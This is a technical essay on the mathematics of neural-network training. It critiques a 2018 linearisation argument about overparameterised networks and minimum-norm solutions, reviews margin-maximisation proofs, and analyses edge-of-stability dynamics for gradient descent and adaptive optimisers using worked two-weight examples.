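A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways, so it may overfit, meaning that it fits the training data well but predicts badly on new data. Deep networks have enough weights to memorise images with random labels. Yet when Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT widened an image classifier until it had far more weights than its 50,000 training images, its error rate on new images did not rise. Theorists could already explain this for linear models. In 2018 the group used linearisation to argue that a deep network near a minimum trains like a linear model, and that the same explanation therefore applies.

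### The argument of January 2018

The argument in *Theory of Deep Learning III* has five steps:

1. Training with squared loss reaches a stable equilibrium w* where the network fits every example.
2. If the network has many more weights than examples, the Hessian at w* has at least one zero eigenvalue.
3. Near w*, the loss is therefore a quadratic function with flat directions.
4. Training near w* is therefore topologically equivalent to training a linear network.
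5. Gradient descent on a linear model, started at zero, finds the solution with the smallest norm, and stopping early acts as regularisation. Deep networks inherit both properties.

For classification, the smallest-norm solution has the largest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example. A large margin keeps the error rate low if few examples lie near the boundary. The group therefore predicted that a very large network could overfit the loss without overfitting the error rate. As predicted, the cross-entropy loss of their image classifiers on new images rose as the networks grew, while the error rate stayed level.

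### The perturbation tests

The group tested the picture of a valley with a flat floor using the repeated-noise experiment described earlier, in which the training loss recovered each time while the weight norm and the loss on new images grew. The classifier had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The noise began after about 1,800 passes through CIFAR-10, once the network classified every training image correctly.

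For comparison, they ran a similar test on a polynomial of degree 30 fitted to nine points of a sine wave. It is linear in its 31 coefficients, so its squared loss is exactly quadratic and has at least 22 flat directions. Gradient descent ran for 250,000 steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.6 added every 4,000 steps. They averaged the results over 30 runs and judged that the two models behaved similarly under perturbation.

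With cross-entropy loss, the weights grow even without noise, though more slowly. In a control run without noise, the loss on new images also rose slightly, which the group attributed to the use of cross-entropy. *Theory IIIb*, a revision from June 2018, reports a run in which the noise stopped after 7,500 passes.

The results fit the group's picture, but they would also fit a valley that is not quadratic. For example, the loss L(x,y) = ¼y⁴ has a Hessian of zero everywhere on the valley floor y = 0, so the linear system predicts that no disturbance ever decays. Under the true gradient flow, a disturbance of y = 0.5 raises the loss to 0.016, which falls to 0.000006 after 100 time units. Noise along x accumulates, so the norm of the weights grows. Plots for this loss would therefore also show the loss recovering and the norm growing.

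The classifier also used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. Multiplying the weights that feed a normalised unit by a positive constant does not change the output, so the loss is flat in some directions, whatever its shape in the others.

A stricter test would follow the disturbance along individual Hessian eigenvectors and check whether each component decays at the rate its curvature predicts. The group recorded only the losses, the error rates and the norm of the weights.

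### Checking the steps

The claim about zero eigenvalues is correct. For a network with one output, the group's theorem requires some layer to have more weights than there are training examples, but the rank count given earlier requires this only of the network as a whole.

The argument first goes wrong at the third step, where the proof sketch expands the loss to second order around w* and then treats the expansion as exact. The group replaces ReLU activations with polynomials, so the loss is a polynomial in the weights. If it equalled a quadratic function on a small ball around w*, it would equal that function everywhere. It would then have no saddle points, because a quadratic function with a minimum has none. But even the two-weight network's loss has a saddle at the origin.

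The group also states the step informally, saying that a quadratic approximates the loss well near w*. This is true at many minima, but it does not follow from stability. For example, ½(ab)² has a singular minimum at the origin. This minimum is a stable equilibrium because gradient flow never increases a² + b², but the Hessian there is zero.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not cover flat directions, so the fourth step needs a theorem that does. Topological equivalence still holds if the minima form a clean surface, which they do for almost every training set when a smooth network has more weights than J has rows. The conclusion of the fourth step is therefore often true, but the argument for it is incomplete.

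The fifth step fails even when topological equivalence holds, because the change of coordinates need not preserve norms. It maps w* to the origin of the linear system whether w* is the smallest solution or a very large one.

The two-weight network with target 1 shows the difference. Gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at (2.06, 0.49), where the squared norm is 4.47, while the smallest-norm minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have squared norm 2. The end point isn't the smallest-norm solution of the network linearised at that point either. That solution is (0.22, 0.92), where the true network's output is 0.2 instead of 1.

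The group acknowledges part of this problem in the supplement to their first memo. They note that early training may change the flat components, so that with squared loss the solution is "not strictly guaranteed to be of minimum norm". They also describe the memo's standard of rigour as that of "a physicist (not a mathematician)" and claim only a qualitative explanation. This is a fair defence of loose proofs, such as the remark that an equilibrium is stable if the eigenvalues of −H add up to a negative number, a condition that a saddle with eigenvalues −3 and 1 also meets. It doesn't help with the fifth step, because a qualitative equivalence contains no information about norms.

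### The revision of June 2018

The group's web page for *Theory of Deep Learning III* now carries a notice that the June memo replaces it. In *Theory IIIb*, they withdrew the smallest-norm claim for deep nonlinear networks with squared loss, because the norm of the solution depends on the path that training takes. They kept the claim for exponential-type losses, such as

L(w) = Σₙ exp(−yₙ f(w, xₙ))

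where each label yₙ is 1 or −1. Cross-entropy behaves in a similar way. If a ReLU network without bias terms classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers this loss, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights.

The new argument relied on a 2017 theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro about linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent makes the weights grow in proportion to log t, and their direction w/‖w‖ approaches the one with the largest margin. The components along flat directions never change, but they become negligible as the norm grows, so the limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights. With squared loss the weights stay finite, so the components along flat directions do not become negligible.

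To extend this to deep networks, the group linearised the dynamics and argued that the weights of each layer converge to a smallest-norm solution of the linear system, up to a scale factor. They then used the Hartman–Grobman theorem to carry the result over to the real network. In the abstract they describe the result as proved, but in an appendix they call the same statement about normalised weights a conjecture.

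The Hartman–Grobman theorem also requires smooth activations, and ReLU is not smooth. The group replied that networks with degree-10 polynomial activations train and predict much like ReLU networks, and that the smoothness condition is probably a technicality.

Another appendix shows why the Hartman–Grobman step cannot work. To match a deep nonlinear network to a deep linear one, the group used the same kind of change of coordinates as in Jongeneel's example, sgn(x)|x|^(ν/μ), which maps a direction with curvature μ to one with curvature ν. The same formula matches the network to any strict minimum with the same number of weights, including minima with larger norms or smaller margins.

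For squared loss, the group constructed a stronger, differentiable conjugacy. They took a linear regression whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(w*, xₙ) and showed that it has the same Hessian as the deep network at w*. The conjugacy relates the regression to the linearised network but does not connect the linearised network to the real one.

### Letting the penalty vanish

The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply if the minimum has flat directions or lies at infinity. To remove both obstacles, the group added a penalty on the squared weights, written here as (γ/2)‖w‖². They claimed that for any γ > 0, the penalty produces a finite minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The theorem would then apply, and they argued that it would also apply in the limit as γ goes to 0.

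This limit has been compared to the pseudoinverse in linear regression. With a penalty of strength γ, linear regression has a unique solution, which approaches the smallest-norm solution as γ shrinks to zero. But gradient flow without a penalty reaches the smallest-norm solution only if its starting point has no component along the flat directions.

In the two-weight network with squared loss, the order of the limits matters in the same way. With any penalty γ between 0 and 1, gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at a = b = √(1 − γ), which approaches (1, 1) as γ goes to 0. With γ = 0 it ends at (2.06, 0.49). For γ = 10⁻⁴, the weights first get close to (2.06, 0.49) and then move slowly along the valley. The difference a² − b² takes about 30,000 time units, or 300,000 steps at η = 0.1, to fall from 4 to 0.01. Dividing γ by a hundred makes this a hundred times longer. A real run with a tiny penalty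 therefore resembles the run without one, unless it lasts much longer than 1/γ.

The group later found that the penalty does not always remove the flat directions either. In an appendix to *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019), they use the network with output a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ from the previous section, this time with the loss

exp(−a₁b₁ − a₂b₂) + (γ/2)(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²)

For γ below 1, its minima satisfy a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂ and a₁² + a₂² = log(1/γ). They form a circle, so the Hessian at each minimum has a zero eigenvalue. The other three are 2γ, 2γ and 2γ log(1/γ). The origin is a saddle for γ below 1, because its Hessian eigenvalues are γ − 1 and γ + 1, each occurring twice, although the appendix describes it as a local minimum.

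The earlier mistake was to overlook that the penalty moves the minimum. At the new minimum, as with squared loss, the second derivatives of the network's output can cancel the added γ. Banburski and colleagues write that this failure "was surprising to us" and report that it was common in simple numerical checks. For deep linear networks, they trace it to the rotations between layers described earlier.

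### Normalised weights

The main argument of the 2019 memo no longer depends on topological equivalence. Banburski and colleagues consider ReLU networks without bias terms, apart from one supplied through the input. For these, multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant. They write the weight matrix of layer l as W_l = ρ_l V_l, where ρ_l is its norm and V_l has norm 1. If ρ is the product of the ρ_l, the output is ρ f(V, x). Write qₙ = yₙ f(V, xₙ), which is positive when the network classifies example n correctly. Gradient flow on the exponential loss then becomes

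dρ_l/dt = (ρ/ρ_l) Σₙ exp(−ρqₙ) qₙ

dV_l/dt = (ρ/ρ_l²) Σₙ exp(−ρqₙ) (∂qₙ/∂V_l − qₙV_l)

Once every qₙ is positive, every ρ_l grows, and ρ goes to infinity. The matrices V_l cannot diverge because their norms stay at 1, so one can study their equilibria even though the original weights have none. The first equation also shows that ρ_l² grows at the same rate in every layer, so the differences between the layers' squared norms stay constant, as a² − b² does in the two-weight network.

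As ρ grows, the examples with the smallest qₙ dominate both sums, because the exponential suppresses the rest. The motion of V_l then increases the smallest qₙ, which is the margin of the normalised network. This explains why training favours a large margin, and the argument does not use a Hessian at a minimum.

The argument still has gaps. Banburski and colleagues assume that the direction of the weights converges. They also treat equilibria of the V_l as maximum-margin solutions, but an equilibrium can be a saddle or a minimum of the margin. At one point they keep only one example in the sum, although several examples often tie for the smallest qₙ at a maximum. For example, a linear classifier with y₁x₁ = (1, 0) and y₂x₂ = (0, 1) has its largest margin in the direction (1, 1), where both examples tie. Keeping only one would point the classifier along that example instead. Elsewhere in the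 memo they use a weighted sum over the tied examples, which gives the correct condition.

### A proof without linearisation

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proves a margin result for a broad class of deep networks by following the path of training directly. The proof requires that multiplying all the weights by any c > 0 multiplies the output by c^m, for some fixed m. A ReLU network of m layers without bias terms has this property. The loss must be of exponential type, and at some time t₀ it must be low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. For the sum of exponentials above, a loss below 1 is enough.

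Under these conditions, they study the normalised margin

min over n of yₙ f(w, xₙ)/‖w‖^m

which does not change if one rescales the weights. The normalised margin can fall briefly during training. But Lyu and Li construct a smoothed version that never decreases after t₀ and whose distance from the true one goes to zero. Their proof for gradient flow covers ReLU networks, kinks included. For gradient descent they need an output with continuous second derivatives away from w = 0, which excludes ReLU, and a sufficiently small step size.

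They also show where the direction of the weights can settle. Consider the problem of minimising ½‖w‖² subject to yₙ f(w, xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n. Its solutions have the largest normalised margin. Every limit of the direction w/‖w‖ points towards a weight setting that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem, known as the KKT conditions:

w = Σₙ αₙ yₙ ∇f(w, xₙ)

Here each αₙ is at least 0 and can be positive only where the constraint holds with equality. For a linear classifier, only the solution with the largest margin meets these conditions. A deep network can have several solutions that meet them, and some may not maximise the margin.

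A network with two weights, a and b, and loss exp(−ab) shows how gradient flow approaches the largest possible normalised margin, and how slowly. The KKT points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the largest possible normalised margin is ½. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², so in a run from (2, 0) the ratio of the weights approaches 1 only because both weights grow. After about 1,200 time units the output is 10, the weights are (3.49, 2.86) and the normalised margin is 0.490. The gap to ½ shrinks as the inverse square of the output, but the output grows only like log t, so cutting the gap to a tenth of that size takes about a trillion time units.

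Lyu and Li saw the same slowness in convolutional networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012.

They also proved that the loss falls as 1/(t(log t)^(2−2/m)) and the norm of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/m). In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio's group had derived an equation that gives the same growth rate for the norm, but only for a single training example and layers of equal norm.

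Lyu and Li note that the way Poggio's group splits the weights into length and direction resembles a step in their proof. But Lyu and Li's theorem does not use the linear system at a minimum, and it applies from t₀ onwards, however far the weights travel. It does not cover squared loss, for which Poggio's group had already withdrawn their claim. It also does not guarantee that the direction of the weights converges, even for smooth networks. As a counterexample, Lyu and Li construct a smooth function with the required scaling property for which the direction keeps moving around a circle forever.

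## Step size: when the linear stability limit misleads

The linear system diverges when the step size η exceeds 2/sharpness, yet deep networks often train at or slightly above this limit. The limit marks where oscillations start to grow. Whether they keep growing without bound, settle into a cycle or die out depends on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss, which the linearisation drops.

### Thresholds for momentum and Adam

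Most practical optimisers combine the current gradient with earlier ones. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, write such an optimiser as a filter:

w → w − η(Q₀g₀ + Q₁g₁ + Q₂g₂ + …)

Here g₀ is the current gradient, g₁ is the gradient one step earlier, and so on. The constants Qⱼ define the optimiser. Plain gradient descent has Q₀ = 1 and no other terms. Polyak momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, has Qⱼ = βʲ.

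This form gives a quick derivation of the threshold. Exactly at the threshold, the displacement along the sharpest eigenvector alternates between δ and −δ, so each update has to cover a distance of 2δ. The gradients alternate in sign too, with size λδ, where λ is the sharpness. Therefore

ηλ(Q₀ − Q₁ + Q₂ − …) = 2

For plain gradient descent the bracket is 1, which gives η = 2/λ. For Polyak momentum it is 1/(1 + β), so the threshold rises to 2(1 + β)/λ. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) proves the Polyak threshold and a lower one for Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights.

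Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. These divisors change during training, so theorists freeze them in a diagonal matrix P to get a linear system. The sharpness of P⁻¹H then replaces the sharpness of H. The last column of the table gives the thresholds for the two-weight network at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2.

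| Method | Largest stable step size | At (1, 1) with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/λ | 1 |
| Polyak momentum | 2(1 + β)/λ | 1.9 |
| Nesterov momentum | 2(1 + β)/((1 + 2β)λ) | 0.68 |
| Adam with P frozen | 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)λ), with λ the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H | depends on P |

Adam's threshold has the extra factor 1/(1 − β) because its momentum term multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β.

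The alternating-sign argument does not cover every optimiser. Lee and Lee test filters with two momentum terms, some of which become unstable through a slower rotation instead of a flip at every step, including one designed to leave the stable region at an angle of 30 degrees. In general, the stability limit is the step size at which a solution z of z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0 first reaches absolute value 1, where Q(z) = Q₀ + Q₁/z + Q₂/z² + ….

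Randomness in the updates can change which curvatures matter. *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* studies methods that estimate the gradient from two values of the loss along a random direction. Their average displacement has the same threshold as gradient descent, but the average squared displacement stays bounded only up to the step size that solves

Σᵢ ηλᵢ / (2(1 − ηλᵢ)) = 1

so every eigenvalue contributes. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), this gives η = 1/3 instead of 1. In a large network with many small eigenvalues, the threshold lies close to 2 divided by their sum. Random mini-batches also shift the threshold, by a different formula.

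### Two losses with the same Hessian

At η = 2/λ the multiplier is −1 and, as the earlier example with a quartic term showed, the dropped terms decide whether the oscillation grows. Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, compare two losses of one weight:

f₊(x) = ½x² + ¼x⁴
f₋(x) = ½x² − ¼x⁴

Both have a minimum at 0 with curvature 1, so their linear systems are identical and both have the threshold η = 2. The exact rules of gradient descent are

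x → −(η − 1)x − ηx³ for f₊
x → −(η − 1)x + ηx³ for f₋

With η = 2.1 and a starting point of x = 0.1, each step on f₊ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1.1 + 2.1x², which is always above 1 and increases with that distance. The distance is 0.68 after ten steps and more than 800 after thirteen. On f₋, the factor is 1.1 − 2.1x², which falls to 1 at x = ±0.218. The weight therefore approaches a period-2 orbit between 0.218 and −0.218, and its distance from the orbit shrinks by about 20 percent per step.

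For other step sizes, the orbit on f₋ lies at ±√(1 − 2/η) and is stable for η between 2 and 3. Above η = 3, Mulayoff and Stich's simulations show more complicated cycles, then chaos, then divergence above η = 4.

The curvature of f₊ rises away from the minimum, so larger oscillations overshoot further. The curvature of f₋ falls, which limits the overshoot. If the step size then drops below 2, the weight on f₋ converges to the minimum it has been oscillating around, but the weight on f₊ has already left its minimum.

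### The condition for one weight

A loss can also stop the oscillation by being lopsided. Write L'', L''' and L'''' for the second, third and fourth derivatives at the minimum, and set η = 2/L''. Expanding two steps of gradient descent in the displacement δ gives

δ → δ − (2/(3L''))(3(L''')²/L'' − L'''')δ³

plus higher-order terms. The oscillation shrinks if

3(L''')²/L'' > L''''

and grows if the inequality is reversed. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, prove that when it holds and L''' is not zero, period-2 orbits exist at step sizes slightly above the threshold. A separate lemma covers some losses with L''' = 0, such as f₋. Gan strengthens the result by showing that gradient descent from nearby starts converges to the orbit.

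The third derivative enters as a square, so it helps regardless of its sign. If the curvature is higher on the right of the minimum than on the left, the midpoint of the oscillation lies slightly to the left of the minimum. The average curvature over the oscillation is therefore lower than the curvature at the minimum. A positive fourth derivative counteracts this by raising the curvature on both sides.

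Squared-error losses usually satisfy the condition. For the loss (g(x) − y)², where g is the model's output and y the target, it reduces to g'g''' < 6(g'')² if g' is not zero at the minimum. Chen and Bruna list sine, tanh, exponential, sigmoid and softplus among the functions that satisfy it, and show that composing two such functions gives another. They also checked the inequality numerically for multilayer networks trained on MNIST.

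### The condition for many weights

In a network with many weights, the oscillation along the sharpest eigenvector v also pushes the weights sideways. Let vᵢ be the eigenvectors of the Hessian with eigenvalues λᵢ. Write Tᵢ for the third derivative of the loss taken twice along v and once along vᵢ, which measures how fast the curvature along v changes as the weights move along vᵢ. Write K for the fourth derivative along v. Mulayoff and Stich prove that stable period-2 orbits exist just above the threshold if and only if

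3 Σᵢ Tᵢ²/λᵢ > K

An oscillation of size p along v adds a gradient of about ½p²Tᵢ along vᵢ. Because this gradient depends on p², it has the same sign at both ends of the oscillation, so the weights shift along vᵢ until the curvature λᵢ balances it, at a distance of p²Tᵢ/(2λᵢ). The shift always lowers the curvature along v, by p²Tᵢ²/(2λᵢ). The fourth derivative effectively adds Kp²/6 to that curvature. Comparing the two effects gives the inequality. Every term in the sum is positive, so including more directions can only make the inequality easier to satisfy.

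Chen and Bruna had suggested applying the one-weight inequality along v as a necessary condition, which would keep only the term where vᵢ = v. Mulayoff and Stich show with an example that this is sufficient but not necessary:

L(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁² + (1/10)x₂² + βx₁²x₂ + (1/10)x₁⁴

The curvatures at the origin are 1 along x₁ and 0.2 along x₂, so the threshold is η = 2 and the oscillation runs along x₁. At the origin, T₁ = 0, T₂ = 2β and K = 2.4. The inequality becomes 60β² > 2.4, so the oscillation is stable only if |β| > 0.2. In the reported simulations, gradient descent settled into a cycle for |β| above 0.2 and diverged below it. The suggested condition becomes 0 > 2.4, which is false for every β.

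The valley explains the number 0.2. For a given x₁, the loss is lowest at x₂ = −5βx₁². Substituting this gives

½x₁² + (0.1 − 2.5β²)x₁⁴

The coefficient of x₁⁴ changes sign at |β| = 0.2. The loss along the valley has the shape of f₊ below that value and the shape of f₋ above it. Along the straight x₁-axis, the loss has the shape of f₊ for every β.

Mulayoff and Stich assume that every eigenvalue λᵢ of the Hessian is positive and that the largest is not repeated. They point out that networks often fail the first assumption, but that penalties on the weights often restore it. However, a deep linear network can keep flat directions despite weight decay, as in the earlier network with two hidden units.

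The assumption is needed because, if λᵢ is zero and Tᵢ is not, no curvature balances the push along vᵢ. The centre of the oscillation then keeps moving towards lower sharpness instead of settling.

### Drift along a surface of minima

Near a clean surface of minima, an oscillation of size p moves the weights along the surface by about

−½ηp² × (gradient of the sharpness along the surface)

at each step. The linear system cannot reproduce this drift, because the movement is proportional to p². It also requires an oscillation that persists, since a quickly decaying one moves the weights only a short distance.

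*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends the stability condition to such surfaces by leaving the flat directions out of the sum. Suppose the condition holds at a minimum and the sharpness changes along the surface there. Gradient descent with η exactly 2/sharpness at that minimum then converges to some minimum on the surface from every nearby start, whereas the linear system at the first minimum would oscillate forever.

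In the two-weight network, a minimum with sharpness s = a² + b² has third and fourth derivatives of 6/√s and 12/s² across the valley. The two sides of the inequality are then 108/s² and 12/s², so the condition holds at every minimum. The sharpness also changes along the valley everywhere except at the two flattest minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Gan's theorem gives an example of a step size at which a minimum is linearly unstable but training still converges. It does not specify how far the weights travel before converging. A minimum with large s satisfies the inequality only by a small absolute margin, so oscillations can become large before the nonlinear terms stop them.

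### The two-weight network at η = 1.05

By the earlier stability test, no minimum of the two-weight network is linearly stable when η is above 1. With η = 1.05, the multiplier across the valley at (1, 1) is −1.1. In the linear system, the displacement in that direction therefore grows by 10 percent per step, while the difference a − b stays the same.

On the line a = b, both weights have the same value s, and the exact rule is

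s → s(1 + η − ηs²)

This is also gradient descent on ¼(s² − 1)², the example for which Chen and Bruna prove convergence to a period-2 orbit. The two points s₁ and s₂ of the orbit satisfy

s₁s₂ = 1/η and s₁² + s₂² = 1 + 1/η

With η = 1.05, the solutions are 0.873 and 1.091. At 1.091, the bracket is 2.05 − 1.25 = 0.8, so the next value is 1.091 × 0.8 = 0.873. At 0.873, the bracket is 2.05 − 0.8 = 1.25, so the next value is 0.873 × 1.25 = 1.091. The output ab alternates between 0.762 and 1.190, and the loss alternates between 0.028 and 0.018 without reaching zero.

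To see whether the orbit attracts nearby starts, consider small deviations in each direction. Along a = b, two steps multiply a deviation from the orbit by 9 − 2(1 + η)², which is 0.595. Off that line, one step of gradient descent gives

a − b → (a − b)(1 + η(ab − 1))

Each step multiplies a small difference a − b by 1.2 when ab = 1.190 and by 0.75 when ab = 0.762. The product of these factors is 0.9, so the difference shrinks by 10 percent every two steps and halves in about 13 steps. The weights oscillate across the valley while drifting along it towards the balanced position, a = b.

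For a general step size, the product of the two factors is 3 − 2η. The orbit is stable in both directions for η between 1 and √5 − 1, which is about 1.236. At higher step sizes, longer cycles replace it.

The sharpness is 2.57 at the upper point of the orbit and 1.29 at the lower one, and the stability limit 2/η = 1.90 lies between them. The weights therefore alternate between a point where the quadratic approximation is unstable and one where it is stable.

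### Three regimes near the flattest minima

MacDonald, Min and colleagues prove in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) that this behaviour is typical for networks with one output and one training example, including products of any number of scalar weights. MacDonald and Vidal extend the theory to any number of outputs and examples, and fix a flawed step in the earlier proof.

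They change coordinates so that x is the position on the surface of minima and y is the displacement along the sharpest eigenvector. Close to the flattest minima, and up to smaller terms, gradient descent becomes

x → x − ζy²∇λ(x)
y → (1 − ηλ(x))y + y³

where λ(x) is the sharpness at x and ζ is a positive coefficient. The displacements along the other curved directions simply shrink. The first equation is gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to y². The second behaves like the rule for f₋, whose cubic term limits the oscillation. Write λ* for the sharpness of the flattest minima. The result depends on η as follows:

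| Step size | Oscillation y | Position x on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/λ* | May grow at first, then decays exponentially | Usually stops before the flattest minima |
| Equal to 2/λ* | Decays as t^(−1/2) | Approaches the flattest minima as t^(−1/2) |
| Slightly above 2/λ* | Settles into a period-2 orbit exponentially | Approaches the flattest minima exponentially |

In the table, t counts steps. In the top row, the weights can start near a minimum that is too sharp for the step size. For example, the two-weight network with η = 0.9 has a threshold sharpness of 2.22. From (1.5, 0.68), which is almost on the valley floor with a loss of 0.0002, gradient flow would end at a nearby minimum of sharpness 2.68. Gradient descent instead begins to oscillate. The output swings as far as 1.38 and 0.49, and the loss rises to 0.13. The difference a² − b² falls at every step, and after twelve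 steps the minimum with the same a² − b² has a sharpness just below 2.22. The oscillation then dies out, and training ends near (1.17, 0.85), where the sharpness is about 2.10.

In the middle row, η = 1. When the two-weight network starts on the line a = b, each weight's distance from 1 shrinks as 1/(4√t), so it is still about 0.0025 after 10,000 steps. The linear system would stay at its initial distance from the minimum forever, so it correctly predicts that the weights don't escape but gets their long-term position wrong. The case η = 1.05 belongs to the bottom row.

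MacDonald and Vidal assume that the loss is squared error, the network is smooth, and its interpolating minima form a smooth surface. The largest eigenvalue must not be repeated near the flattest minima. The flattest minima must themselves form a smooth surface, and the sharpness must curve upward in every direction that leaves this surface while staying within the interpolating minima. Each flattest minimum must lie on a short straight segment, along the sharpest eigenvector, that gradient descent maps into itself, as it does the line a = b. A combination of third and fourth derivatives must also be positive, and constant to first order at the flattest minima. At η = 2/λ*, the positivity requirement is Mulayoff and Stich's inequality without the flat directions.

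These are strong assumptions, but MacDonald and Vidal verify all of them for matrix factorisation, where the network is a product of weight matrices, under the conditions on layer widths and the target matrix given earlier. With two layers of 2 × 2 matrices, the weight space has eight dimensions, the minima form a four-dimensional surface, and the flattest ones form a two-dimensional surface inside it. The theory therefore has to cover surfaces of flattest minima as well as isolated ones. In simulations with three layers of 2 × 2 matrices, five runs in each regime followed the predicted pattern.

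The theorems apply only when training starts near the flattest minima and, in the bottom row, when the step size is slightly above the threshold. MacDonald and Vidal say the theorems don't explain how training gets near these minima, or why the sharpness of a network rises earlier in training.

### How close to the threshold training ends

The example that ended at a sharpness of 2.10 finished relatively far below its threshold of 2.22. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often end further below 2/η than deep networks, whose final sharpness lies just under it.

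Gan's analysis of losses of the form l(ab), a function of the product of two weights, gives a formula for the gap. The key quantity is

α = 3(l''')² − l''''l''

evaluated at the minimum of l. If α is positive and η is small, a run that starts slightly above the threshold goes through three phases. The output first settles close to a period-2 orbit while a² + b² hardly changes. The weights then follow the orbit as a² + b² slowly falls and the oscillation gets smaller. Once the sharpness is below the threshold, they converge to a minimum of sharpness

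2/η − 3(l'')⁴η/α

up to smaller terms. For l(z) = (z² − 1)², a squared error with a slightly more complicated output, the gap is 8η. With η = 0.01, training would end at a sharpness of about 199.92, against a threshold of 200.

For the two-weight network, l is exactly quadratic and α is zero, so the formula does not apply. Only the product ab then stabilises gradient descent, and its effect is weak, so the oscillation grows large and carries the weights well past the threshold. The two-weight network is a correct example of orbits and drift, but a poor guide to how tightly a real network stays at the limit. Gan shows that binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for two-class classification, has positive α.

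### Evidence from trained networks

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of many networks throughout full-batch training. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it stayed at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* later described this oscillating phase.

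In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers and tanh activations, trained with η = 0.01, learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. After the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate with growing amplitude along the sharpest eigenvector, as the linear system predicts. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. Training recovered, and the loss continued to decrease unevenly.

They then ran gradient descent on the quadratic approximation of the loss, taken at points on the edge of stability. These runs diverged quickly while the real network kept improving, which led the researchers to conclude that the regime is "inherently non-quadratic". This is the most direct evidence against using the linear system there, because the runs being compared have the same network, starting weights and step size, and differ only in whether the loss keeps its derivatives above the second.

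The pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activations, and with both squared error and cross-entropy. It also appeared in a deep linear network and in a transformer trained on text. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually fell at the end of training, as the network's predictions became more confident. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

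For standard image classifiers, a step size small enough to avoid the threshold would be impractical. Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow for a VGG network and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a step size below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, it took 329 steps.

With Polyak and Nesterov momentum, the sharpness also rose to the linear stability thresholds given by the formulas in the table and levelled off there.

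Lee and Lee (2026) trained an image classifier with ten optimisers, each at step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to 1, for 200,000 steps with batches of 4,096 images. They multiplied each step size by the sum of the constants Qⱼ, which is the optimiser's total response to a steady gradient. On this scale, the runs with small steps almost coincided for all ten optimisers and followed gradient flow. At intermediate step sizes, the sharpness ended above its starting value, and the optimiser still made little difference. The sharpness followed the optimiser's own threshold only at large step sizes, where it fell in proportion to 1/η. A small convolutional network and a small vision transformer showed the same three ranges.

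Some of the runs at the smallest step sizes had not trained for long. With an effective step size of 10⁻⁶, 200,000 steps cover only 0.2 units of gradient-flow time, whereas VGG needed about 15 units in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. Those runs therefore don't show that a fully trained network would stay below the threshold.

Methods that estimate gradients from loss values also have an edge of stability. *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* reports that, for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues settled slightly below 2/η, while the largest eigenvalue did not settle near 2/η. This agrees with the linear stability threshold for these methods.

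*Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (Wang and Roberts, 2025) tests which directions cause the oscillation. In a small network trained on images of clothing, the sharpness reached 2/η at step 131 and fell steeply around step 149, and training was stable again by step 154. Training became stable when Wang and Roberts removed the part of each update along eigenvectors with ηλ above 2, and unstable when they kept only that part. The linear system therefore identifies the unstable directions correctly. Wang and Roberts conjecture that training recovers because the leading eigenvectors rotate, which the linear system leaves out because its Hessian is fixed.

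The theorems about orbits only partly fit these observations. Most of them assume one largest eigenvalue with a clear gap below it, but Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also rise until they level off near 2/η. Several multipliers are then close to −1 at once, and the oscillations along different eigenvectors can affect each other. A stable period-2 orbit along a single direction does not determine what happens in that case.

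### Using the threshold without trusting the linear system

From all but exceptional starting points, gradient descent with a fixed step size η cannot converge to a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, so many stability analyses rule out such minima. But it can circle one for a long time and converge to it after the step size falls. In the two-weight network at η = 1.05, the weights circle (1, 1), which the linear analysis rules out. Lowering η to 0.9 then lets them converge to (1, 1) or very close to it, because the large steps have already removed most of the difference a − b. The minima that training can reach therefore depend on the whole schedule of step sizes.

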